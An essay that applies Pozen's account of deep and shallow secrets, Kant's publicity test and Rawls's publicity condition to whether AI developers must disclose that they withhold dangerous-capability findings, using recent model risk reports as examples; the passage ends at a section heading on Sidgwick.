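# Must an AI company announce that it is withholding risk information? The publicity condition and second-order publicity

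## What a company keeps secret when it withholds a risk finding

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They publish some of what they find in model reports, system cards and risk reports, but not all of it, because some results could help a person who wants to do harm and others would expose trade secrets.

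Withholding a result raises two separate questions, whether the developer may keep the content from the public and whether it must say openly that it is withholding something and explain why. Political theorists and lawyers studied the second question for governments long before anyone asked it of AI companies. Keeping the content from the public is first-order secrecy, and being open about that decision is second-order publicity, a term from the political theorist Dennis Thompson.

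Suppose a developer tests a new model before release and finds that it gives real help with a dangerous biological task. Only the testers and a few managers know. Call this result the biology finding. The developer has four options.

A company can publish a risk finding. OpenAI did something close to this in 2025, when it announced that it would treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for grading dangerous abilities. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and had chosen the rating as a precaution. In 2026 it published a High rating in the same domain for GPT-5.5 Instant.

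A published risk rating can still leave out a lot of information. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that benchmarks, which are sets of fixed-answer questions graded by computer, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For the other kinds of test, it found that readers have too little information to work out what the measured performance means.

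The second option, open withholding, is to withhold the finding, say so, and give reasons. The developer might write that it has removed the results of one biological test because they could help someone cause harm.

The third is silent withholding, in which the developer leaves the finding out of a report that looks complete. Readers would have trouble noticing, because reports differ so much in what they contain that a missing test looks like one more difference in reporting style. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a common reporting standard called STREAM. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, yet each included useful details that the other two lacked.

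The fourth option is denial. The developer writes, or tells a journalist who asks, that its tests found the model gave no meaningful help with biology. Unlike silence, which leaves readers' beliefs unchanged, denial gives them a false belief and a reason to stop looking.

### What can be secret besides the content

When a developer withholds a risk finding, five things can be secret or public: the content, the fact that the developer is withholding something, the reason, the rule it applied, and who outside the company has seen the content. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published several documents that show how a company can disclose some of these while keeping others secret.

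In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic kept secret only the content of the passages it had redacted. It disclosed in a one-paragraph notice that it had removed text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. It also disclosed part of its rule for redaction, which is to remove commercial details only where the public benefit of printing them would not justify the exposure. According to the notice, an internal Stress-Testing Team and technical employees more broadly could read the full text, some external reviewers would be able to, and Anthropic would ask all the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic had used nearly the same paragraph in its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, but with a slightly narrower test for misuse, under which the text had to increase the risk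 "directly".

A notice can also be much less detailed. In the table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, section 7.7 appears only as "Appendix redacted", and the only explanation is a footnote citing public safety considerations. Readers learn that an appendix exists and the general reason it was withheld, but not its subject.

A company can publish its rule for withholding information before applying it. In a 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks, Anthropic commits to disclosing the existence of each redaction in a public risk report. It aims to add a brief justification, but warns that this will often be "very high-level". A developer could still break such a rule without telling anyone, so publishing the rule does not guarantee that the public will learn of any particular redaction.

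METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed part of Anthropic's February report. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it worked from a version with five passages that the public version lacks, so readers of the review know that somebody outside Anthropic has read the missing text. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, went further and published test results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. From 2 to 9 April 2026, it tested two pre-release versions with one layer of biological content filtering switched off. On tests of expert-level knowledge, the model scored higher than all the human experts.

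For the biology finding, the four options make the following public:

| Option | Content | Fact of withholding | Reason | Rule applied | Outsiders who have seen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Public | Nothing to announce | None needed | None needed | Everyone can see it |
| Withhold and say so | Secret | Public | Public, often in general terms | Public if the developer cites it | Public if the developer names them |
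| Leave out silently | Secret | Secret | Secret | Its use here is secret | Secret |
| Deny | Secret, with a false statement in its place | Secret | Secret | Its use here is secret | Secret |

### Deep and shallow secrets

Open and silent withholding hide the same content, but only open withholding lets outsiders know there is something to ask about. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the terms "shallow secret" and "deep secret" for this difference in 1988, and *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) applied them to governments. Pozen gives the example of an employee whose boss has held a closed-door meeting about her performance. If she knows about the meeting but not what people said there, the secret is shallow, and she can decide whether to find out more. If she has no idea the meeting took place, the secret is deep, and no amount of vigilance helps her. Scheppele concluded that deep secrets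 are presumptively unjust, though Pozen notes that some are innocent, such as a surprise birthday party.

People who request government documents often run into this difference. The National Security Archive, a research organisation that files requests under the US Freedom of Information Act, points out that it is hard to request information without knowing it exists.

Scheppele wrote mostly about two private parties, typically the two sides of a contract. Pozen thought that dividing secrets into deep and shallow was too crude for a government, where some offices know a secret, others suspect it and the public has no idea. He instead placed secrets on a continuum and proposed four measures of depth. These measures fit a frontier developer better than Scheppele's two-party account does, because a developer has staff, a board, outside testers, regulators and millions of users. Pozen's argument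 that citizens have a claim to know fits a company less well, because it rests on a government's authority coming from its citizens.

Pozen measures a secret's depth partly by how many people know it exists. The fewer who know, the deeper the secret and the more likely it is to last, because fewer people can leak it or piece it together. If the developer silently omits the biology finding, only the testers and a few managers know that something was withheld, whereas announcing a redaction tells everyone who reads the report.

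How deep a secret is depends partly on what sorts of people know it. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, which only the agency's leadership and the White House know about. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers barely changes the number of people who know, but it may change the outcome, because the lawyers' main duty is to enforce the law and they may try to stop the plot. Similarly, a company's biology finding is a deeper secret if only the people who want to ship the model know of it than if a safety team, an independent board and an outside laboratory know too, even though the public is equally ignorant in both cases. Anthropic's policy makes use of this by giving many employees the unredacted risk reports, and they can object if they think the public version omits too much.

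A secret's depth depends partly on how much outsiders know about it. People who don't know a secret's content can still know the process that produced it, so a published rule for keeping secrets makes each secret under it somewhat shallower. How much shallower depends on whether the rule led anyone to expect this kind of secret. Pozen's example, taken from the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, is the US government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War. Everyone knew that the country was at war and that the military kept secrets, but hardly anyone would have guessed at those experiments.

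Hardly any secret is deep if it is described broadly enough, and Pozen offers no categorical answer on how specific the description should be. The choice matters a great deal for the biology finding. Someone who has read a published rule such as "we remove details that could help someone cause harm" would expect a laboratory procedure to be missing, but would have much less reason to expect that the model gives real help with a dangerous task. A developer could cite the rule for withholding both the procedure and the finding and claim that the public had notice of both, but the claim would be weak for the finding itself.

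**How soon they know.** Pozen's test is whether people learn of the secret while they can still influence the decision. If the public hears of the assassination plot just after the killing, the plot was still a deep secret. For the biology finding, that decision is whether to release the model. A notice on release day lets a customer or legislator react, but it comes too late for anyone who would have argued against the release. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months rather than with each new model, though it also promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

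On this scale, publication leaves nothing secret except perhaps some details. Silent withholding creates a deep secret as long as few people know and outsiders have no reason to suspect. Denial tends to make the secret deeper, since Pozen counts active steps to mislead observers as adding depth. Open withholding creates a shallow secret, though how shallow depends on the wording. Pozen's definition requires that the public understand it is missing relevant information and have some ability to estimate the content. "We removed the results of one biological test" meets both conditions, while an appendix with its title blacked out meets the first but barely meets the second.

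The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case between those two, from Anthropic's report of August 2026. The company redacted one incident in full. It had also used one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, to check the draft against internal records for omissions, and it published the output. That output included the objection that the incident was among the most informative about model alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its makers intend) and that the report could have included an abstracted version. Readers know the incident's general subject and that the decision to remove it was open to dispute, but not what happened.

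The same news story also reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms through which outside contractors rated and tested Anthropic's models. The February risk report does not mention this. Anthropic later said that the report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. Scheppele defines a secret as information that someone intentionally conceals, so if Anthropic's account is right, this omission was not a secret. But a reader in February could not have distinguished a problem Anthropic didn't know about from one it had silently withheld.

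It is hard for a company to stay silent about a finding once outsiders suspect it exists. In a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office in 2026, members of the US Congress asked Anthropic whether it could now affirm that the three security incidents it had disclosed were the only ones, and what its review of 141,006 test runs had covered. A developer that was silently withholding a fourth incident would have to respond to such a letter by disclosing the incident, openly refusing to answer, or denying that there was one.

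Shallow secrets can still do harm. Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argues in the *Washington University Law Review* that governments have also used them to conceal illegal conduct. People may know that an agency is withholding something and still be unable to find out that it broke the law.

### The grounds for withholding

The reason developers give most often in their own documents is misuse, meaning that the information could help someone cause harm. A related reason is security. When Anthropic outlined its planned security controls in October 2024, it kept the description general to avoid compromising its defences. Developers also withhold training methods, technical details of models and other trade secrets for commercial reasons. Anthropic's policy allows redactions for public safety, intellectual property, legal obligations such as export controls and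 contracts, and individual privacy, and the list is not exhaustive.

A developer with the biology finding could easily cite two further grounds that are not on that list. It may regard the result as unconfirmed because the test was small or nobody has repeated it. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-5 and published its precautionary rating anyway. The developer may also fear causing alarm if newspapers and the public take the result for something worse than it is. Each of these grounds has to be judged separately.

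Suppose for now that at least one of these secrets is justified, because publishing the details of the biology finding would help someone start an outbreak. The developer can keep those details out of its report whether or not it announces that it is withholding them. Must it announce this?

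## Kant's publicity test and how to run it

The oldest test that bears on this question is Immanuel Kant's, published in 1795 in the second appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace*, his essay on how states could end war for good. In Jonathan Bennett's 2010 English version, Kant writes that all actions affecting the rights of others "are unjust if their maxim is not consistent with publicness". A maxim is the general rule a person or organisation acts on, stated with its purpose. "We keep salaries secret so that rivals cannot poach our staff" is a maxim, whereas "we did not print Anna's salary" only describes an act.

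Kant reaches the formula by setting aside the content of particular laws. He thinks all legal claims still share one feature, that they could be made public. He can't conceive of a justice that nobody could know about, so he concludes that a claim which couldn't be made public is not a claim of justice. He gives no further proof and compares the formula to an axiom.

A maxim can fail Kant's test in two ways. It can be self-defeating, meaning that stating it openly would ruin the plan, so whoever acts on it has to keep it secret. Or stating it openly would turn everyone against the plan. Kant thinks we can foresee this universal opposition without asking anybody, because a maxim that everyone is bound to resist must threaten everyone with injustice. He puts both failures into one sentence and does not say whether a maxim has to fail in both ways to be unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's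 *Publicity* (2005, last revised 2021) points out that his own examples all involve self-defeat.

Only the maxim has to pass the publicity test. According to the same entry, an action can be right even if the person could not successfully disclose the action or their private motives for it. So a rule can be fit to publish even if particular actions under it stay secret.

The test is also hypothetical. The person running it imagines publishing the maxim and works out what would happen next. Novak (2025), in *Kant's principle of publicity, global governance, and international negotiations*, cites the political theorist Simone Chambers on how odd it is that a person can carry out a test of publicity alone and in private.

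Finally, the test is only negative. A maxim that fails is unjust, but one that passes may be unjust too. Kant's reason is that somebody with enough power doesn't need to hide their plans.

Although Kant had peoples and states in mind, his formula covers any action that affects other people's rights, and he says that it belongs to ethics as well as to law. A developer that releases a model after making the biology finding affects the safety of people who never agreed to the risk, so we can reasonably run the test on its maxims. Whether a company owes the public as much openness as a government does is a further question.

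### The affirmative principle

At the end of the appendix, Kant adds the affirmative principle that a maxim that needs publicity to achieve its aim agrees with both right and politics. He argues that a policy that works only in the open must serve an end that the whole public shares, which he takes to be happiness. It must also remove people's distrust, which it can't do without respecting their rights. He gives no example and leaves the details for another occasion.

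Those details never appeared, and scholars disagree about how the two principles fit together. Novak reports Domingo García-Marzá's view that they may be inconsistent. Anyone can run the negative test in their head, but the affirmative principle seems to depend on whether the public actually approves. On Allen Wood's simpler reading of the affirmative principle, a policy that needs publicity needs popular support, and it can get that support because it fits what everyone wants. Novak finds it unclear how to put the affirmative principle into practice.

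A simpler objection is that threats need publicity too. A tyrant who plans to shoot protesters deters nobody if he keeps the plan secret, and his need to announce it does not make it just. So the principle provides at best weak evidence in a maxim's favour. It gives some support to a developer's promise to mark every redaction, because the promise doesn't help readers unless they know about it.

### Kant's own cases

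Kant first applies the negative test to rebellion. He grants that a tyrant has violated the people's rights and that deposing him does him no injustice, but concludes that rebellion is still wrong. He imagines the people founding a state and asks whether they would dare to publish a maxim of rebelling on occasion. If they did, they would be claiming a lawful power over their ruler. He would then not be the ruler, and the state they meant to found could not exist. The maxim fails the test because it works only if kept secret. The ruler, by contrast, can openly announce that he will execute the leaders of any revolt. Kant assumes that the ruler has irresistible power, so the announcement does him no harm.

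According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument assumes that a ruler must have absolute power and that no state can exist without such a ruler. Anyone who thinks a constitution can limit a ruler will reject the first assumption and need not accept Kant's conclusion.

His annexation case is more convincing. A small state divides the territory of a larger one, which needs continuous territory to survive. Kant asks whether the larger state may absorb the small one, and answers that the larger state could not let this maxim become known. Other small states would unite against it, or rival powers would fight it for the small state. Publicity would make the plan unworkable, and he takes that as a sign that the plan is wrong.

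Two more of Kant's cases concern states. A ruler might want to break a treaty whenever the state's survival depended on it, but if he said so in advance, nobody would make treaties with him. A group of weak states might want to attack a growing neighbour before it harms them, but if they announced this, the neighbour would attack first. Kant rejects both maxims. But as *Kant's Spies* (Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez, 2025) points out, he later allows in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that, where no common law binds states, a lesser power may attack a neighbour whose growth threatens it. If his later view is right, the fact that announcing a maxim would defeat it is not a reliable sign that the maxim is unjust.

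### Where the test goes wrong

Powerful people can announce unjust rules without defeating the rules' purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a version of the annexation case in which the large state knows that nobody will help its neighbour. The state can then publish its maxim and invade anyway. The stronger a despot is, the more maxims he can safely publish. Kant's formula allows for this, because passing the test doesn't prove that a maxim is just. But this weakness means that the test gives the least protection to the people who most need it. A developer whose customers had nowhere else to go could also publish an unfair rule and lose no business.

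The test also rules out some just plans. Suppose the police announce that they will raid the local mafia next Tuesday. The gangsters will hide and the raid will fail, so a maxim that includes the date defeats itself once announced. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that the raid is unjust. The 2017 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds other such secrets, including the date of a currency devaluation and a threatened writer's hiding place.

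Spying raises the same problem, and here Kant would have accepted the harsh result. He condemned the use of spies, though he never ran the publicity test on it. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez think espionage would be the first practice to fail the test, because it can't work without secrecy. They argue that banning all spying goes too far, since a right of self-defence means little to a state that is not allowed to find out whether anyone is about to attack it. They also discuss Operation Crossbow, in which the Allies used a double agent to feed false information to the German command during the Second World War. The Germans shortened the range of their rockets, and part of London escaped severe damage, but the plan would have failed if the Allies had announced it.

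The obvious reply in the police case is that the police were acting on a rule something like "we raid criminal gangs without warning", not a maxim about Tuesday, and they can publish that rule without harming any raid. But then the result depends on how generally the maxim is worded, which is the hardest of the difficulties. The more specific the wording, the more likely publication is to defeat the maxim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the test forbids too much if we must always use the specific wording and too little if we may always use a general one. Kant does not say which level is correct.

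An example that the entry takes from the legal philosopher David Luban shows how much the wording of a maxim matters. Suppose the real goal of the courts is to keep the peace, and people accept verdicts more readily if they believe the goal is justice. The maxim "let people wrongly think that we pursue justice, because this keeps the peace" defeats itself once published. According to the entry, officials could publish a more general version without defeating it: "when we can best pursue one legitimate goal by letting people think we are pursuing another, we let them think so". That seems too quick, since people who knew that their courts followed such a rule would have good reason to doubt what the courts claimed to be doing. Still, the general version is much easier to publish than the specific one. Similar rewording could help an agency that refuses to confirm or deny that a document exists,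 and even the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that people might have to hide a right rule from the public.

### Luban's repair

Kant does not explain why self-defeat should be a sign of injustice. Luban proposed an explanation in 1996, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls sound. On his account, self-defeat shows that a maxim is unjust only if whatever defeats it rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. If people would reject a doctrine merely because they like simple ideas or dislike demanding ones, their rejection is not evidence of whether the doctrine is just.

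To apply the repair, we have to look at who would defeat the plan and whether they would be right to.

| Plan | Who defeats it once it is public | Are they justified? | Sign of injustice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex a small neighbour | Small states that unite, and rival powers that want the land | The small states are, since they are defending their independence | Yes |
| Drop treaty promises when survival is at stake | States that refuse to make treaties | Yes, nobody has to accept a worthless promise | Yes |
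| Attack a growing neighbour first | The neighbour, by striking sooner | Only if it was not planning an attack itself | Depends on the neighbour |
| Raid the mafia on Tuesday | Gangsters who hide | No | No |
| Mislead the Germans about their rockets | German commanders who correct the range | No | No |

The repair handles the police raid well. It also makes sense of Kant's change of mind about weak states, because whether the stronger neighbour may strike first depends on what it was planning. In the annexation case, the rival powers' motives are no better than the large state's, but Luban requires only that the resistance be partly justified.

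Rebellion fits less well because nobody in Kant's argument reacts to the published maxim. The people cannot create a ruler with final authority while keeping that authority for themselves. We could recast the case so that the ruler refuses to rule on those terms, but then we would have to decide whether a ruler is entitled to demand unconditional obedience, which is the question the test was supposed to settle.

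The repair also doesn't solve the problem of power. If nobody can resist the large state, nothing defeats its plan and there is no reaction to examine. The natural extension is to ask whether people would be justified in resisting if they could. This goes further than Luban's suggestion and brings self-defeat much closer to Kant's other way of failing, universal opposition. But it gives the right answer, because the invaded state would be justified in fighting back whether or not it had an army.

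The repair helps with half of the problem of how generally to word a maxim. A just plan no longer needs vague wording to pass, because the police can test the maxim with the date in it. So it makes sense to test the most specific wording first, and to be suspicious of anyone who insists on starting with a general one. But the repair can't stop people from choosing vague wording to hide what they are doing. For example, "We keep confidential what is best kept confidential" is too vague to provoke a reaction.

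Kant thought his test was easy to apply because it required no prior view about who was in the right, but the repaired test requires a moral judgement about the people who would resist. It is still useful, because that judgement is often easier than the one we started with. For example, it is easier to see that gangsters have no right to a warning than to say in general when the police may keep secrets.

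### Running the test on the biology finding

Putting these pieces together gives a procedure that a developer could follow:

1. Write down the maxim, including its real purpose.
2. Suppose that everyone it affects knows the maxim, and work out how each group would react.
3. Check whether any of these reactions would defeat the purpose.
4. If one would, decide whether the people reacting would be justified.
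5. Whatever the answer, consider whether fair-minded people who set aside their private interests would all oppose the maxim.

The first maxim to test is specific: "We withhold the result that our model gives real help with this biological task, so that nobody uses the model for it." The developer can't publish this maxim without publishing the result. People who want to cause an outbreak would learn which model to use and what to use it for, so the purpose fails at step 3. Under Kant's unrepaired test, the developer is acting unjustly, as are police who keep the date of a raid secret.

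Step 4 reverses that verdict. Would-be attackers defeat the purpose by turning to the model, and they have no justification for doing so. Customers might demand stronger filters, and legislators might want the company to delay the release. These reactions are justified, but they don't defeat the stated purpose, since they would also make misuse harder. They would defeat a different purpose, such as releasing the model without a dispute. Step 1 therefore requires the real purpose, because a developer that writes down a flattering one learns nothing from the test.

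The specific maxim may also cover more than its purpose can justify. The finding includes the general fact that the model gives real help in biology, the task it helps with, and the method testers used to get that help. OpenAI has publicly rated models as High in biology, so at least one developer thinks it can safely disclose something close to the general fact. If OpenAI is right, preventing misuse is a good reason to withhold the task and the method but a poor reason to withhold the general fact. A developer that wants to withhold the general fact would then need another purpose and would have to test it separately.

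A developer could instead adopt a general maxim, "We withhold details that would help someone cause mass harm, and say when we do." If the developer publishes this, would-be attackers learn only that it is keeping some details from them, which they could have guessed. The wording of a particular notice might still give something away, but publishing the maxim does not defeat its purpose.

At step 5, it is hard to see why fair-minded people would all oppose this maxim. They are all at risk from an outbreak, and they know from the notices which reports have gaps. Some might object that the developer alone decides which details are dangerous. That is a serious objection to who applies the rule, but they could make it and still accept the rule itself. So the general maxim passes, which shows only that Kant's test gives no reason to reject it. A developer could still follow it in bad faith, for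 instance by treating an embarrassing result as a dangerous detail.

A developer could also publish a rule that does not promise to announce each case of withholding: "We withhold details that would help someone cause mass harm, and do not say when." Publishing it would tell attackers nothing useful, so the rule would still serve its purpose. Readers would know that any report might have gaps, but not which reports do. Some would object, but it isn't obvious that all fair-minded people would. Kant's test requires a rule that could be made public, and this one may qualify, so the test does not clearly require a developer to announce each case.

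A developer's reason for staying quiet can change this. Suppose its maxim is "we leave out dangerous details without saying so, so that readers think nothing is missing". If it published that maxim, readers would justifiably stop treating its reports as complete. The maxim defeats itself, and because the readers' reaction is justified, it fails even with Luban's repair. Denial fails for the same reason. Nobody who had read the maxim "we say our tests found nothing, so that people stop asking" would believe the developer's statement.

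So the test is stricter about deception than about silence. Much of the silent withholding developers might want to do would probably involve some deception, since a report that looks complete encourages readers to think it is. But a developer would have a defence under Kant's test if it had warned readers that its reports might have unmarked gaps.

### Whose reaction counts

Step 2 is about how real people, including criminals, would behave, while step 5 is about an imaginary public of fair-minded people. Kant's text gives some support to each, and scholars still disagree about which audience he meant.

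Most people who interpret the formula itself think Kant has an ideal public in mind. Kevin Davis, whose work both Novak and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rely on, takes Kant to mean rational citizens who care about the common interest. One argument for this reading is that Kant calls the opposition to an unjust maxim "necessary and universal", and no real public is certain to oppose anything unanimously. Novak adds that a real public might not condemn an unjust action at all. But Kant's examples don't fit this reading. Small states that unite and rulers who fear no revolt are real political actors, and their actions depend on how much power they have.

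Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez also describe the test as an ideal dialogue between an agent and an ideal public that responds to the maxim. But they call for actual disclosure of spying, writing that, following the principle of publicity, "even intelligence actions should be announced in due time". They do not say how long a state may wait. The equivalent for a developer would be to publish the biology finding once it was safe to do so, which would demand more than having a rule that could be made public.

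Kant also wrote about actual publics. In *What is Enlightenment?* (1784) he defends the freedom of scholars to address the reading public, a real audience that Novak distinguishes from the theoretical one in the test. *Toward Perpetual Peace* itself contains a "secret article", under which rulers should let philosophers speak openly. *Kant on the Political Obligation of Philosophers* (2025) interprets this as part of a gradual move towards a republic, with rulers first letting philosophers speak in public and learning from them in secret, and then extending the same freedom to all citizens.

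A real public can also be misled. Silvestrini (2026), in *A Weapon of Mass Distraction*, discusses Kant's remarks on the English revolutionaries of 1688, who forced James II from the throne but claimed he had abdicated voluntarily. Kant thought they invented this story because openly claiming a right to depose a king would have made the constitution contradict itself. The public could judge only the maxim they announced, not the one they acted on. A developer could likewise publish one rule for redactions and follow another.

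Some scholars do not choose between abstract and empirical readings of publicity. Zilber (2016), in *Zum Geständnisse zu bringen*, finds problems with treating "public" as either purely abstract or radically empirical. *Kant's Principle of Publicity*, a Turkish study, finds support in Kant's philosophy both for reading the principle as a way of thinking and for reading it as requiring an actual public debate.

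The ideal reading fits Kant's formula better, since he says we can apply it by reason alone. But it is a poor procedure for a company to rely on, because the manager who imagines the fair-minded public may also want to ship the model, and nobody outside would know how the exercise went or whether it took place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luban's practical answer is that the best way to get officials to make policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that the policies actually will.

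Zinkin (2016), in *Making the Ideal Real*, goes further and finds in Kant a moral duty not to keep our maxims secret. If she is right, a developer must actually publish its rule for withholding information, not just imagine publishing it. But the duty covers only maxims, so a developer could fulfil it by publishing the rule without revealing whether it had ever applied the rule to a finding like this one.

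## Rawls's publicity condition and Sidgwick's defence of secret rules

The political philosopher John Rawls set a more demanding publicity condition than Kant's. His theory of justice requires that people know the principles they live under and know that everyone else knows them too.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their class, their talents or even which generation they belong to. Nobody can then design principles to favour themselves, and Rawls holds that the principles they would agree to in this "original position" are just.

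In section 23, Rawls sets five conditions that a principle must meet before the people choosing principles may consider it. It must be general, which excludes principles that name particular people. It must apply to everyone, rank competing claims, and serve as the final court of appeal. It must also be public, meaning the people choosing assume that everyone will know as much about the principles as if they had agreed to them. Someone who has made an agreement knows its terms, knows that the other parties know them, and knows that those parties know he knows them.

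Rawls's publicity condition requires more than that everyone follow the principle. Suppose every household in a village takes only its fair share of water from a well, but each believes that its neighbours cheat. Everyone follows the rule, but the condition isn't met because nobody knows that the others do. Rawls wants principles that have good effects when everyone openly acknowledges them.

Rawls does not claim that publicity is part of what "right" means. He says a definition can't settle a fundamental question by itself, so the condition is only as good as the theory it belongs to. He therefore has to give reasons to anyone who rejects it.

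### Why Rawls wants public principles

Most of those reasons appear in section 29, where Rawls compares his two principles with the principle of average utility, under which a society should make its members as well off as possible on average. Roughly, his principles guarantee everyone equal basic liberties and allow inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off.

Rawls holds that people must be able to keep their agreement on principles of justice in good faith. The choice is final, so nobody should accept a principle unless they could live with it even as one of its losers. Under the principle of average utility, some people might have to give up their freedom so that others could gain more, and Rawls doubts that anyone could honestly promise in advance to do so.

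He also argues that public principles can make a society stable. People who have long seen their institutions openly satisfy fair principles tend to want to do their part. Under his two principles, everyone can see that they benefit. Under average utility, the losers would have to care enough about other people's gains to accept worse prospects for their whole lives, which he considers an extreme demand.

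His remaining reason is self-respect, which he thinks normally depends on respect from others. A society expresses that respect when it publicly commits to arranging inequalities for everyone's benefit. If it instead asks its poorest members to accept less for the sake of the average, it makes it harder for them to be confident of their own worth. For the same reason, people in the original position would accept a duty of mutual respect, which includes being willing to explain their actions, especially when they overrule someone else's claims.

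Utilitarians can reply that self-respect makes people better off, so average utility already includes it. And if people would be better off believing in Rawls's principles, a utilitarian government could teach those principles. Rawls uses the publicity condition to rule this out. Utilitarians may not raise average utility by encouraging people to adopt non-utilitarian principles, so if an openly utilitarian society damages self-respect, they must accept that damage. But Rawls admits that this follows from his own stipulations, so a utilitarian who never accepted the publicity condition can ignore this argument.

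Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, distinguishes three levels of publicity. At the first level, citizens accept the same principles of justice, know that others accept them, and can recognise that their main institutions satisfy them. At the second, citizens also share the general beliefs that support the principles, such as beliefs about how institutions work, because they can reach these beliefs by commonly accepted methods. At the third, the full justification for the principles is available to anyone who wants it, though nobody has to study it.

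A rule for withholding information could be public at one level but not at the others. A developer that publishes "we withhold details that would help someone cause mass harm" has made its rule public. To let readers judge the beliefs behind the rule, it would also have to publish general evidence that such details make attacks easier, which it could do without printing the details. To make the justification public, it would have to explain how it weighs the danger of misuse against readers' need to know. A one-paragraph redaction notice has little room for that evidence or explanation.

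### From a society's principles to a company's rule

Rawls's condition governs principles for what he calls the basic structure of society, meaning the main political and economic institutions that shape people's prospects in life, so it does not apply directly to a company's decision. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls holds that principles of justice constrain associations from outside but do not apply to their internal life. A just state would therefore need public principles for deciding what companies may keep secret, but it does not follow that each company must run its own affairs by public principles.

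Rawls says in *A Theory of Justice* that the five conditions hold for the choice of all ethical principles, not only principles of justice. But they are conditions on principles, and a decision to remove a passage from a report is not a principle.

Rawls's reasons apply to AI companies better than the condition itself does. He focuses on the basic structure because it deeply affects people's lives and they can't easily leave it. Customers who dislike a company's terms can usually go elsewhere. But the risk from the biology finding also falls on people who never used the model, and they can't opt out of it.

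So it is reasonable to ask that people be able to know about and accept a rule that allocates risk among them. Imagine people who don't know whether they will be the developer's shareholders, hospital workers, or residents of the city where an outbreak begins. They would probably accept a rule that keeps dangerous details secret, because it protects all of them. They would have much less reason to let the developer also hide the fact that it is withholding something, because this would take away their chance to ask questions and give them nothing in return, unless the notice itself helped an attacker or did other harm.

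The duty of mutual respect carries over more easily, because people owe it to one another whatever institution they work for. When managers decide that other considerations outweigh the public's interest in a finding, they override a claim, and they should be willing to explain why. This is weaker than a duty to volunteer the explanation. But people can't ask for the reasons behind a deep secret, because they don't know it exists, so the managers' willingness to explain doesn't help them if the finding is withheld silently.

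### What people must be able to know about a public rule

The philosopher Andrew Williams analysed Rawls's idea of a public rule in 1998. On his analysis, a rule is public if people can have common knowledge of whom it covers, what it requires and how far people comply with it. Common knowledge means that everyone knows these things and knows that the others know them too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out closely related requirements. A rule's success must not depend on some people's ignorance of it. Its demands must be clear enough to guide action. People must also be able to get the facts they need to apply it. Rawls uses this requirement to argue that justice should govern the distribution of things like rights and income rather than welfare, because nobody can measure welfare accurately. Finally, others must be able to verify overall compliance, though not necessarily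 each person's. A duty not to litter meets this requirement because we can find out how much people litter overall without watching every pedestrian.

The compliance requirement is the hardest for a rule about secrecy to meet, because outsiders can see litter but not a well-kept secret. If a developer publishes the rule "We withhold details that would help someone cause mass harm, and do not say when," which Kant's test did not clearly reject, everyone can know whom it binds and roughly what it requires. But nobody outside can know whether the developer has used the rule once or fifty times, or has used it to hide an embarrassing result. The rule is therefore not fully public by Williams's standard.

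If the developer marks each omission, readers can see how many there are and where they fall, but they need an outside check to tell whether the missing text fits the rule. Because aggregate compliance is enough, a developer with a good reason not to mark a particular omission could instead publish a yearly total of its unmarked omissions, sorted by reason. People would have to trust the developer's count and would learn less than from individual notices, but they would know roughly how much the developer was leaving out.

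Williams gives three reasons for wanting public rules. People can't freely endorse the constraints they live under unless they know what those are. Citizens who can see one another doing their part enjoy a kind of friendship, much as members of an orchestra need to hear one another to enjoy playing together. And institutions last longer when people can see that they are just. The argument about endorsement applies well to a company and the strangers its products affect, though the argument about friendship hardly applies.

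Williams was arguing against G. A. Cohen, who thought justice requires people to consider the worst-off when they choose a job. Williams objected that nobody could tell whether a neighbour was complying, because they would need to know which other jobs she could have taken and how hard she would have found them. Cohen replied that good faith can be enough. In Britain during the Second World War, people expected everyone to "do his bit". Nobody could have said exactly how much sacrifice this required, or whether every neighbour was making it, yet Cohen thought justice required it.

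A developer could borrow this reply and say that it applies its secrecy rule in good faith, so the public should not expect proof. The Stanford entry suggests that good faith may be enough when people give up little compared with what their efforts achieve, but that as they give up more, they need more assurance that others are complying. An outbreak could do people great harm. In Cohen's example, people judged sacrifices they were making themselves, whereas with the biology finding the developer judges its own good faith while other people carry the risk. The British ethos was also not a secret, so Cohen's example doesn't support hiding the rule itself.

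### Sidgwick's argument for secrecy

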